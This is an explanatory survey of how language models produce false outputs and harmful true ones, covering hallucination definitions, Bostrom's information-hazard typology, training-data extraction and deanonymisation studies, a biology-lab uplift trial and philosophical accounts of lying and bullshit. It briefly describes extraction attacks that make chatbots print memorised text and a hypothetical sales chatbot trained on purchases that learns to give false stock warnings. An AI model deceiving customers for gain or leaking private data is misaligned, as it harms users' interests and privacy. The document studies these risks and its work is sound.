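# Information hazards and false outputs from language models: concepts, risk taxonomies and evidence of harm

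## What a false output is and how it can lead to harm

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to generate text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, as do tools that summarise records, draft documents and write code. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI for work and learning by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

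The text that language models generate can do harm in two ways. Some harm comes from true statements, such as a person's private address. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the risk from spreading harmful true information an information hazard. Other harm comes from statements that are false but sound right. Current models still sometimes give false information, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that existing techniques lower the failure rate, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require. A false statement leads to harm only if someone sees it, believes it and acts on it.

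### How a model produces text

For any stretch of text, a language model computes how likely each possible next word (or piece of a word) is. After "In Britain, cars drive on the", a well-trained model assigns a high probability to "left", a lower one to "right" and next to nothing to "banana". The software picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text until the answer is complete. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a survey of risks from the AI company DeepMind, write the probability of a whole sequence *w* of *n* words as the product of these single predictions:

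p(w) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here p(w₂ | w₁) stands for the probability of the second word given the first.

The probabilities come from training. A model contains many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, an algorithm processes the training text in batches and adjusts the weights to make each batch more probable under the model. A second stage, post-training, refines the model, often to reduce false statements. Recent "reasoning" systems also generate intermediate steps before giving a final answer.

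Most systems choose each word with a little randomness, because always picking the most likely word tends to produce poor text. The same question can therefore get different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to respond only if the date was known. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

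Pretraining rewards a model for matching its training text, whether or not that text is true. This often produces true outputs, because people write many true sentences. But they also write novels, jokes, mistakes and lies, and "pigs fly" may appear in the training text more often than many facts do. A false sentence can also be almost identical to a true one, as "birds cannot fly" is to "birds can fly", and some sentences, such as "Obama is president", are true in one year and false in another. Carefully selecting the training text would not remove the problem. Weidinger and colleagues describe a model trained on two true sentences, "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". The model may well give a fair probability to "Leila owns a cat", which fits the pattern but may be false.

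Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that the statistical goal of pretraining leads to some errors even when the training text contains none. The result does not apply to a program that always answers "I don't know", but only because such a program does not model language. They also reject the common explanation that language models make errors because they are mere autocomplete, since the proof covers any model fitted to the distribution of language, whether or not it works word by word. They think the analysis also applies to systems that search for documents before answering.

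### Nonfactuality, hallucination, misinformation and disinformation

Writers on the subject use several words for falsehood, and one false claim, that Britain drives on the right, can illustrate them all.

An output is nonfactual if it does not match the facts, whatever the cause and whether or not it harms anyone. For example, if a novelist asks a model for a story set in a Britain where everyone drives on the right, the story is nonfactual, but it deceives nobody and is what the novelist wanted.

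A hallucination is a fluent output that is false, or that its sources do not support, and that nobody requested as fiction. If a tourist asks a plain question about traffic rules and the chatbot's answer puts British drivers on the right, that is a hallucination. No one intended the error; it came out of the model's statistics. The word has little to do with its medical sense of perceiving something that is not there, as *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance on generative AI from the US standards agency, prefers "confabulation" and notes a complaint that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to a machine. (Confabulation is itself a term from psychiatry.)

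Misinformation is false or misleading information spread without intent to mislead. The tourist who believes the chatbot and repeats the rule on a travel forum spreads misinformation by honest mistake. Weidinger and colleagues also apply the word to the chatbot's answer, so the answer can be both a hallucination and misinformation.

Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone makes or spreads to mislead. A prankster might have a model write fifty official-looking notices announcing that Britain has switched sides. The false claim now originates in a human decision, and the model may have followed its instructions perfectly. In *Information disorder*, an influential report for the Council of Europe, Wardle and Derakhshan (2017) instead reserve "disinformation" for falsehoods that people share to cause harm, and add "malinformation" for genuine information that people spread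 to cause harm. A hoax meant only as a joke is hard to classify under these definitions.

The boundaries of hallucination are the least settled, partly because an output can conflict with facts about the world or with a source. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with world knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations. A chatbot that correctly summarises an outdated leaflet is faithful to its source but factually wrong. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday will occasionally be right, but *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey, counts such an unsupported statement as a hallucination even when it is true. Hallucination and nonfactuality therefore only partly overlap, so a study that counts one has not necessarily counted the other.

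Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, proposes a still broader definition, under which any statement that leads the reader to a false belief counts as a hallucination, even if it is literally true. His example comes from a computer-written basketball report: "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team, and most readers will assume he played for the Grizzlies. The example shows that checking sentences one by one against a database can miss a real defect. But because the definition depends on a statement's effect on the reader, nobody could count hallucinations without first knowing what readers concluded. For tracing how harm comes about, it helps to distinguish an error in the output from its effect on the reader.

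### From output to harm: the traveller in Britain

According to NIST, confabulation can lead to harm when users believe false content, often because of its confident tone, and then act on it or promote it. Weidinger and colleagues invented an exchange in which a user asks how traffic rules differ between the UK and India and receives the false answer "In the UK, you drive on the right!" They add that a driver who follows false rules in a new country could cause an accident.

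The model first has to produce the sentence. It would rarely do so for this fact, because the training text almost certainly contains the correct rule many times. Kalai and colleagues expect errors most on arbitrary facts that rarely appear in the training text, such as a birthday mentioned in a single document. The model may also abstain, which means that it outputs a refusal or "I don't know" instead of an answer.

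The traveller then has to see the answer. A filter might check it against a reference work and block it, or she might stop reading before the part about driving.

If she reads the false output, she may still not believe it, because she may have seen evidence against it, such as a car chase in a British film. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a video of a cat scuba diving, which is false but probably harmless because it defies common sense. How credible an output seems depends on what the reader already knows, how much she trusts the source and the setting in which she sees it.

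For a false output to cause harm, the person who believes it must also act on it. Our traveller may go everywhere by train. If she rents a car, she will see from the right-hand steering wheel and the first oncoming traffic that the chatbot was wrong. Professionals' work often includes similar checks. *Could NLG systems injure or even kill people?* (Reiter, 2020) describes RoadSafe, an experimental program that wrote weather forecasts for the engineers who decide which roads to grit against ice. A vague phrase such as "far Southern regions" might have led them to leave an icy road untreated, contributing to a serious crash. But road engineers consult several data sources and draw on years of experience, so a poor forecast would have caused harm only if these checks had also missed the error.

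A driver on the wrong side of the road may not hurt anyone, since an injury also requires another car or a pedestrian, and too little time to react. One crash, however bad for the people in it, would hardly change the country's beliefs about chatbots or road signs. What a society trusts would change only after many such cases, or wide publicity for a few.

The probability that an answer leads to an injury is the product of the probabilities of each step, given the steps before it: the chance that the answer is false, the chance that someone sees it if it is false, the chance that she believes it if she sees it, and so on. If any of these is close to zero, the traveller is unlikely to be hurt. But one factor can rise as another falls. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that a model which is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one which is right half the time, because people would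 come to rely on it heavily. As an invented example, suppose the better model gets 1 answer in 100 wrong and users accept 90% of its answers unchecked. Then 1,000 answers leave 9 false beliefs. If the worse model gets half its answers wrong but users accept only 1% unchecked, 1,000 answers leave 5. The argument includes no measurement of whether people really become this much less careful as models improve.

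A false output can cause harm even if no human reads or believes it. An AI agent, a system that acts with limited human oversight, can book the wrong ticket or delete the wrong file because of one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a heightened risk because people have less opportunity to step in before a failure does damage. A false output can also spread beyond the person who received it. The traveller who stays on the train but posts the rule on a forum passes it to readers who never used the chatbot. Weidinger and colleagues recount that in May 2023 several news outlets believed an AI-generated image and reported an explosion at the Pentagon that had not happened, and the US stock market briefly fell.

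### Technical failure, harm to a person, epistemic harm and societal harm

The chain makes it easier to say which kind of trouble a given writer has in mind.

A technical failure, which lies entirely in the first step, is a model or system not doing what it is meant to do, described without reference to who is affected. What counts as failure depends on the purpose. A pretrained model that gives some probability to "Britain drives on the right" is reproducing the patterns of its training text, as its designers intended, but a travel assistant that prints the same words has failed. Knowing that a system has failed also doesn't tell us how serious the consequences could be. In his later essay, Reiter compares two errors in a summary of a medical consultation. A false statement that the patient was vomiting could lead to inappropriate treatment, but a false statement that the patient's wife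 was vomiting probably would not.

Epistemic harm is damage to the ability of a person or community to form true and well-grounded beliefs, and it can occur as soon as someone believes a false answer. The traveller on the train is not injured, but she is worse informed than before she asked. One mistaken belief about traffic is a minor harm. A habit of accepting answers without checking them would be more serious, even if all the answers happened to be right for a week.

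Harm to a person in the ordinary sense, such as injury, lost money or legal trouble, comes later in the chain of events. NIST notes that calling something a harm presumes a baseline that the AI system makes worse. A traveller who gets wrong advice from the chatbot is worse off if she would otherwise have read a correct guidebook, but may not be if a relative would have given her the same wrong advice.

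Societal harm is damage to shared institutions, practices or trust that cannot be measured by adding up individual losses. A hundred separate collisions are harms to individuals. But if so much travel advice proved false that the public came to doubt accurate road-safety notices, the damage would extend to people who had never received a wrong answer. Weidinger and colleagues describe a related worry that synthetic media will make it easier to dismiss genuine evidence of wrongdoing as fake. That harm could occur even if nobody believed a falsehood that a model produced.

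### Which evidence bears on which step

Research methods differ in how far along the chain they reach.

| Step | Kind of trouble | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The system produces a false statement | Technical failure | Theory, benchmarks, audits of public chatbots |
| Someone sees it | None yet | Audits, data on use |
| She believes it | Epistemic harm | Experiments with people |
| She acts on it | Depends on the act | Experiments, case reports |
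| Someone suffers a loss | Harm to a person | Case reports, court rulings, incident records |
| Many cases alter what people trust | Societal harm | Studies of whole populations |

A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, can measure how often a model's answers are wrong under test conditions, but not whether they would mislead anyone. Weidinger and colleagues warn against using factual accuracy as a measure of a model's ability to misinform people. Yet most of the safety evaluations they had collected by October 2023 tested the AI system alone, and few studied its users or its wider effects.

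We can learn more from experiments with people, but these have to stop short of injury. In his 2020 essay, Reiter describes one by Timothy Bickmore, in which volunteers asked the voice assistants Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant about invented medical scenarios. Some of the advice could have led to death if anyone had acted on it. The scenarios were deliberately difficult and no one was harmed, so the experiment shows that such harm is possible but not how often it happens.

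Case reports start with a loss that has already occurred. They can show that every step from false output to harm has happened at least once, but they do not count the false answers that people ignored. Effects on society take the longest to observe. Weidinger and colleagues argue that researchers can forecast these effects but can measure them only after a system has been in wide use for some time, and by then many other influences on public trust have changed too.

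## Information hazards: harm from true outputs

The traveller in Britain was in danger only because the chatbot's answer was false, but true answers can be dangerous too. Suppose a woman has moved house to escape a violent former partner, and he asks a chatbot where she lives. Her old address would send him to the wrong house, but her new one would lead him to her. Nobody would believe anything false in that case, and a more accurate model would make the harm more likely.

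### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, "(true) information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He leaves out harm from false information because many of the ways it happens are obvious. For example, a person who wrongly believes that a cancer-causing drug is safe may take it. He also leaves out harm from words used as commands, such as a dictator saying "Invade that country!", which causes harm without informing anyone.

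The definition requires only a risk of harm, so a statement can be an information hazard even if no harm follows. Convergence Analysis, a research group, suggests the weaker phrase "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, because otherwise the label might cover all of biology. The group also points out that people often wrongly limit the term to facts that harm whoever learns them. The woman in the example already knows her own address, and the danger is that someone else will learn it.

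### Six ways for information to travel

Bostrom classifies information hazards first by how the information is passed on. In a data hazard, specific details create the danger, such as a weapon's blueprint or the woman's new address. In an idea hazard, a general idea is enough to create the danger. For example, a burglar who asks a chatbot how to find empty houses may need only the suggestion to look for holiday photographs online.

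An attention hazard can arise even when the facts are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and must search for the best, so pointing to a promising one makes their search easier. For example, a model that ranks a hospital's published security weaknesses by the damage each could do helps an attacker choose which to exploit, even though it reveals no new facts. Attention hazards matter especially for language models because people often use them to select and summarise public material.

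People also learn by imitation, and Bostrom calls the resulting risk a template hazard. A reader could pick up a fraudulent caller's pacing and tone from a realistic script of the call, even if the script contains no explicit advice. A signalling hazard arises when an action indirectly reveals something hidden about the sender. If a company's chatbot refuses to discuss employees only when they are under investigation, each refusal reveals that the employee is being investigated. An evocation hazard comes from how information is presented. A vivid and accurate description of a car crash may distress a survivor who could have read a dry summary calmly.

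### What the information does

Bostrom also classifies information hazards by their effect, and any mode of transfer can combine with any effect. The table lists the types most directly relevant to language models, with invented examples.

| Type of hazard | How true information does harm | Example with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy | An enemy becomes more dangerous by learning it | An attacker learns which software a hospital has not repaired |
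| Intellectual property | A rival obtains a firm's protected work | A coding assistant prints one firm's private code for a competitor |
| Knowing too much | Having the information makes someone a target | A chatbot shows a clerk evidence of her manager's fraud, and he finds out |
| Embarrassment | Disclosure causes distress or damages a reputation | A summary of a man's old posts reveals his illness to an employer |
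| Disappointment | Bad news causes suffering | A patient pastes in scan results and reads a correct, fatal diagnosis alone at night |
| Biasing | A true fact strengthens an existing bias | An overconfident investor asks only about his successful trades and gets an accurate list |
| Role model | A bad example invites imitation | An accurate account of a celebrity's suicide leads a vulnerable reader to copy it |
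| Misuse of information infrastructure | A system works as intended but serves a harmful purpose | A police state has a model read private messages and list likely dissidents |

Bostrom foresaw something close to the last example when he asked readers to consider how useful it would be for a twenty-first-century Stalin to search citizens' emails, including those written before he came to power. His list also includes an "artificial intelligence hazard", but this refers to the danger from an advanced system's abilities and goals, not from its statements.

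The typology does not include estimates of how common or serious these harms are. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms. He also warns that secrecy serves the people who hold the secrets, and that clumsy attempts to suppress information can draw attention to it.

### Leaking and inferring

Weidinger and colleagues applied the concept to language models in 2021. The "information hazards" area of their taxonomy lists three risks: leaking private information, correctly inferring private information, and leaking or inferring other sensitive information, such as military or business secrets.

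In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues classed leaks as already observed and the other two entries as still anticipated. Lee Luda, a chatbot released by the South Korean company ScatterLab, had disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. A class-action lawsuit followed, and the company was fined for harvesting users' data without consent.

A leak and a correct inference may feel the same to the person concerned, but in a leak the model reproduces private details from its training text. Developers can guard against this by removing such details from the text or by using differential privacy, a family of training methods that limit how much any single record can affect the model. Neither measure stops a model from inferring a man's religion from his own messages, because the inference relies on patterns in what other people wrote. Weidinger and colleagues suggest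 that the remedy for inference may depend on the application. For example, a recruitment tool could be prevented from making certain kinds of inference.

The third entry is harder to deal with. They note that a truthful answer to a question about suicide methods is a poor one because it misses the chance to direct the person to a helpline. Hospitals sometimes give frail relatives of a newborn in intensive care only part of the bad news until support is in place, but a chatbot has no such arrangement. Disclosure can also protect people, however, and the authors doubt that any simple rule would block harmful truths without censoring useful ones.

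### Evidence that models repeat their training text

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) gave the first large demonstration of leaks. They generated many samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked out 1,800 that looked memorised and checked them with OpenAI. More than 600 were word-for-word training text. One gave a person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number, all accurate. GPT-2 hardly overfitted, meaning that it predicted its training text little better than new text, so the result contradicted many researchers' assumption that only overfitted models memorise individual documents.

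Carlini and colleagues also defined a measure of how troubling such memorisation is. A string *s* is *k*-eidetic memorised if someone can get the model to produce it and it appears in at most *k* documents of the training set *X*:

|{x ∈ X : s ⊆ x}| ≤ k

Reproducing the spelling of a common word, which has a very large *k*, raises no concern, but some of the extracted personal details had *k* = 1. All of the extracted text was already public, but the researchers argue that a leak can still violate privacy if it moves information out of the setting in which someone shared it. The person with the fax number had posted the details as a contact for a software project, not for chatbot users.

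The 600 samples did not show how much GPT-2 had memorised overall. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested nine open models whose training text anyone can search. They generated a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from each and looked for runs of at least 50 tokens that matched the training text exactly. Such runs made up between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output. The version of ChatGPT they tested seemed at first to repeat almost nothing, because its training as an assistant had hidden the memorised material without removing it. The team then found a way to make it print training text.

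In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) hand-checked 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet) in a public training set. They then gave models from the Pythia family the text that immediately preceded each one. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the details exactly, and the smallest reproduced 2.7%. Email addresses were reproduced most often, at nearly 20% for the largest model. An attacker would rarely have the exact text before a personal detail without also having the detail, so these figures are a better measure of what the model has stored than of the danger to the people listed.

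Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, question even the first reading. If a prompt contains the name Maria Olsen, a model can guess maria.olsen@gmail.com without ever having seen it. For each detail *s* and prompt *p*, they therefore measured how much of the answer the prompt already gave away:

c(s, p) = (length of the longest string that s and p share) / (length of s)

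The study covered three multilingual models in 32 languages. The largest model completed only about 1% of email addresses correctly. The average score was 0.90 for those addresses and 0.50 for the ones it got wrong. The success rate fell almost to zero when the prompt gave away less than half of the answer. The models could also complete addresses that were not in their training text if the clues were strong enough.

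The two studies used different models and training sets, so neither refutes the other. Subramani and colleagues did not control for clues in the prompt, so some of their 13.6% may be lucky guesses. Guessing from names does not easily explain why the largest Pythia model completed 14% of the IP addresses, although nearby text sometimes lists similar addresses. How the model arrived at Maria Olsen's correct address makes little difference to her, but it matters to the developer, because deleting every copy of the address from the training text would not prevent a guess. However, a guess that anyone could make from her name adds little to the risk she already faced.

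Models also produce fake addresses that look real, so Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, count an extracted address only if they find it in both the original archive of company emails and the models' training data. They found that extraction rises with model size and with how often a detail is repeated in training.

Most of this research uses small open models, because companies keep the training data of their commercial systems secret. Researchers can get around this secrecy by testing whether commercial models reproduce famous books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced more than 70% of the first Harry Potter novel without their safeguards being bypassed, although most experiments with other books recovered 10% or less. A bestseller appears in many copies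 and quotations, so the result is weak evidence of whether a model would reproduce a private address that appears once.

### Evidence on inferring who people are

Inference has received much less study. *Position* (2025), which argues that privacy is about more than memorisation, reports that only 5.8% of published work on language model privacy deals with inferring people's traits indirectly. *Beyond PII* (2025), a study of how users try to protect themselves, lists location, age, income and sex among the traits that models can infer from text, and notes a shortage of real-world data for testing this.

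The strongest recent evidence is on identifying people from what they post online. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real names on LinkedIn. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases and mostly abstained in the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

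The researchers acknowledge that people who publish their real names are probably easier to find than people who hide them. They therefore ran a second test on transcripts of scientists describing how they use AI, which the AI company Anthropic had released after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who talked about their past research, the agent appears to have identified nine. It named two others whose published profiles conflicted with the transcripts, and it refused or abstained in the remaining 22 cases. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand and could not fully confirm them.

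A skilled investigator could have used the same clues. Lermen and colleagues think the change is in how much time and money the search takes. Many people who write under a pseudonym have been safe because nobody would spend hours finding them, and a search that takes minutes and costs a few dollars removes that protection. Researchers ran the experiment as a test, so it does not show how often anyone does this to real victims. But it does demonstrate correct inference, which Weidinger and colleagues could only anticipate in 2021.

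### Evidence on dangerous knowledge: a trial in a biology laboratory

Bostrom's examples include the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, and many people worry that chatbots could help a novice make a biological weapon. Language models do well on written biology tests, but this does not show whether their answers help people do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

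The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

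The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) achieved. Chance easily explains this difference. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but this difference also fell just short of statistical significance. In an analysis planned after the trial, pooling all the tasks gave an estimate that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62. The AI group also got further on average, with a larger share completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

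So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It was designed for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates observed, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one. It provides no evidence about the stronger models released since, novices with more practice in using AI, or trained biologists.

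The comparison group also had search engines, textbooks and videos, so the trial measured what a model adds to information already available. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. The models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and the AI group requested correct materials no more often than the comparison group. Because of these errors, the trial partly tested the protection that false outputs can give, as well as the danger of true ones.

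### Must information be true?

Bostrom put the word "true" in brackets in his definition, and philosophers disagree about whether it belongs there. Luciano Floridi holds in *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information* (2004) that information must be true, so false information is not a kind of information.

One of his reasons is a puzzle about measurement. An older theory, due to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap, measures the content of a statement by how much it rules out:

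content(s) = 1 − P(s)

Here P(s) is the probability that the statement is true. "It will rain tomorrow at noon" has more content than "It will rain tomorrow" because it rules out more possibilities. But "It will rain tomorrow and it will not" has a probability of zero, so it gets the highest possible content score even though it is useless for planning. Floridi avoids this problem by requiring information to be true, which excludes contradictions.

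James Fetzer replied the same year in *Information: Does It Have To Be True?* He defends the view that information is meaningful data, whether true or false, and that adding "it is true that" to a piece of information is not redundant. Everyday speech supports this view, since people can ask whether the information on a website is correct without contradicting themselves. Don Fallis, in *What Is Disinformation?* (2015), also uses "information" for anything that represents the world as being some way, accurately or not. This lets him define disinformation as misleading information that has the function of misleading people, and he allows that disinformation can be literally true.

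Bostrom's term excludes falsehoods whichever side of this dispute is right. The bracketed "true" in his definition is redundant if Floridi is right, and limits the definition to one kind of information if Fetzer and Fallis are. Anyone who wants to include falsehoods therefore needs a practical reason, and several kinds of output seem to provide one.

### Hard cases

A true answer can mislead. Suppose a user asks whether a new drug is dangerous, and the chatbot correctly replies that none of the patients in the trial died. The trial had only twelve patients, but the user concludes that the drug is safe. Similarly, every score in Reiter's basketball report was right, but the reader still drew a false conclusion. The chatbot's answer fits Bostrom's definition of an information hazard because true information contributed to the harm. It can also be classified as misinformation because of the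 belief it produced, and Weidinger and colleagues accordingly put misleading information in their misinformation area. Such cases can fall under what Bostrom calls ideological hazards, where true information does harm by combining with false or incomplete beliefs. He remarks that the best response to partial information may be to provide more. In this example, the chatbot should mention the number of patients rather than withhold the trial result.

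Suppose a chatbot states that a real teacher has a conviction for theft when he has none. The statement falls outside the definition of an information hazard because it is false, even though the damage to his reputation looks just like an embarrassment hazard.

One of Bostrom's own examples seems to allow some false outputs to count as information hazards. Bob believes everything in a certain scripture, which contains a command to drink sea water. If someone correctly informs him of the command, he may drink and be harmed. Bostrom counts this as harm from true information, because the scripture does contain the command. Similarly, it is true that the chatbot called the teacher a thief, and a head teacher who trusts chatbots may dismiss him on learning of it.

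But this argument would make every false output an information hazard, because whenever a model prints a falsehood, it is true that the model printed it. Bostrom's exclusion of false information would then exclude nothing. A more useful test is which belief causes the harm. If the head teacher believed only that a chatbot had printed the accusation, and not the accusation itself, she would have no reason to dismiss anyone. The harm comes from believing the false accusation, so evidence against it could in principle undo the damage. The woman hiding from her former partner has no such remedy, because her address is correct.

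**Dangerous instructions with errors.** Suppose a set of instructions for something dangerous has ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Classifying the whole text as true or false is a poor way to judge its risk. An error may make the plan fail, or it may cause an accident that injures the user or a neighbour. A novice may not notice the error, as Hong and colleagues suggest when they discuss why their participants gained so little, while an expert may correct it quickly. Even if every detail is wrong, the text may still convey the general idea, which is an idea hazard. The risk depends on how much the text adds to what a particular reader can already do. NIST's guidance, discussed in a later section, puts weapons information in a separate category from confabulation.

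**An answer whose truth nobody knows.** A user gives a chatbot a politician's speeches and asks whether he has the early signs of dementia. The chatbot answers yes. He has had no tests, so nobody can say whether this is an information hazard or a hallucination. Bostrom's definition requires that the statement be true, not that anyone know it, so the answer has a correct classification that is of no use to the person who must decide whether to allow it. That person can only weigh both possibilities:

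expected harm = p × (harm if true) + (1 − p) × (harm if false)

Here *p* is the probability that the answer is true. Both harms may be large. Weidinger and colleagues point out that when an employer or a government relies on inferences about sensitive traits, people can suffer discrimination whether or not the inferences are correct. In the Hacker News experiment, the agent named 251 people and was right about 226 of them. If a stalker had run the same search, most of the answers would have exposed the person he was looking for, but about one in ten would have led him to a stranger, and he could not have told from the name alone whether it was the right one.

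### Should the term cover falsehoods?

The last two cases give the best reasons for widening the term. A company that reviews outputs before release often cannot tell whether they are true, and a filter for private details or weapons instructions would work badly if it had to check the facts first. A wider term would let one policy cover a home address whether or not it is current. It would also match the way many people use the word "information".

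The drawback is that one term would then cover problems that call for opposite treatment. Developers reduce harm from false answers by making models more accurate and by helping users check them. Greater accuracy does not protect the woman in hiding, and it may make inferences about people and instructions for weapons more dangerous. A single score for "information hazards" could stay level while a model's false answers became rarer and its harmful true ones more common. Blocking true information is also more likely than blocking falsehoods to deprive readers of something they need, such as news of a security flaw in their own software.

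It is therefore better to keep Bostrom's narrow meaning of "information hazard" and to use a phrase such as "harmful output" when the truth of an answer is mixed or unknown. A company can still apply one filter to true and false outputs, but to judge whether the filter is worth using, it has to count true and false statements separately wherever it can tell them apart.

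## What is wrong with a plausible falsehood: philosophical accounts

In October 2023 a philosopher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident. ChatGPT replied that Major had stepped too close to the edge while greeting people at a garden party in the summer of 1992, and had come out soaked and smiling. Fisher (2024) recounts the exchange in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*.

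Something seems wrong with the story, even though it would hardly injure anyone, even Major, and nobody set out to deceive Fisher. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with it.

Harming a person means leaving her worse off, while wronging her means failing to treat her as one ought to. A doctor who reads a neighbour's medical file out of curiosity wrongs her even if she never finds out and loses nothing. A storm can harm people but cannot wrong them, because it has no obligations to them. If ChatGPT is more like the storm than the doctor, any wrong in the pond story must have been done by people, such as those who built the system, sold it or repeated its answer.

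### Lying

On the traditional definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and intends someone else to believe. Nothing suggests that ChatGPT had such a belief or intention when it generated the pond story, so it did not lie in this sense.

This reasoning may not hold for every system. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) expect that describing some advanced systems as having beliefs and goals will become useful. They suggest that a good method for attributing beliefs would predict what a system does when it is working competently and would correspond to the computations that cause its behaviour. A system with beliefs and intentions of this kind could lie in the ordinary sense.

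Evans and colleagues do not think the danger depends on settling that question. They define an AI "lie" without mentioning belief, as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no selection for truth. Suppose a shop trains a sales chatbot only on whether customers buy. The chatbot may come to warn every customer that stock is running out, because the warning increases sales. A false warning would be a lie in this sense if it depended on its effect on sales and not on the actual stock. One can test this by asking whether the chatbot would give the warning whether the warehouse was full or empty, but would drop it once it stopped raising sales.

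The pond story is probably not a lie even on this wider definition, since nobody stood to gain from it. At most, one could suspect that training had favoured answers that accept the premise of the user's question.

### Bullshit

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who pay no attention to it. Fisher's example of a bullshitter is a visiting politician who tells a crowd that its people make the town wonderful. He neither knows nor cares whether this is true, as long as the crowd thinks he is sincere. Frankfurt thought this indifference made bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are".

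Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, apply the idea to chatbots:

1. Any statement produced with indifference to its truth is bullshit.
2. ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth of its output. If it has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has intentions, they are to produce convincing, human-like text, because that is what its designers built it to do.
3. Its output is therefore bullshit, including the sentences that happen to be true.

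They call this "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims, and they are less sure that chatbots have one. Their own aim is partly practical, since the word "hallucination" can lead engineers to look for the fault in a system's inputs, as if the system had misperceived something.

Fisher objects that a mindless thing cannot be indifferent to the truth of what it says, because it does not say anything. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach may form the word "hi", but neither the wind nor the stones have said anything. If speaking requires intentions and ChatGPT has none, then ChatGPT does not speak and so cannot be a bullshitter.

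She nevertheless sees an important difference. Engineers designed ChatGPT to produce meaningful sentences in reply to questions, and readers take those sentences as information. Her definition therefore does not mention minds. A system engages in "mindless bullshitting" if it answers a fact-seeking prompt with a factual claim without first assessing whether the claim is true.

Under this definition, whether a chatbot is bullshitting depends on how it works. A chatbot that composes its answer from word probabilities alone is bullshitting, but one that first compares a draft with reference texts, or passes a calculation to other software, is not. Many chatbots now search the web before answering, so they no longer bullshit all the time in Fisher's sense. She accepts that the check may be poor and the answer false. She says that even a system that checked every answer and released only the false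 ones would not be bullshitting. Her definition covers only whether a system checks its answers, and leaves open how good a check users are owed.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) raise a different objection in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* They think Frankfurt's description fits a model that has only been pretrained. But companies then adjust their models, partly for accuracy, so the finished product is not wholly unconcerned with truth.

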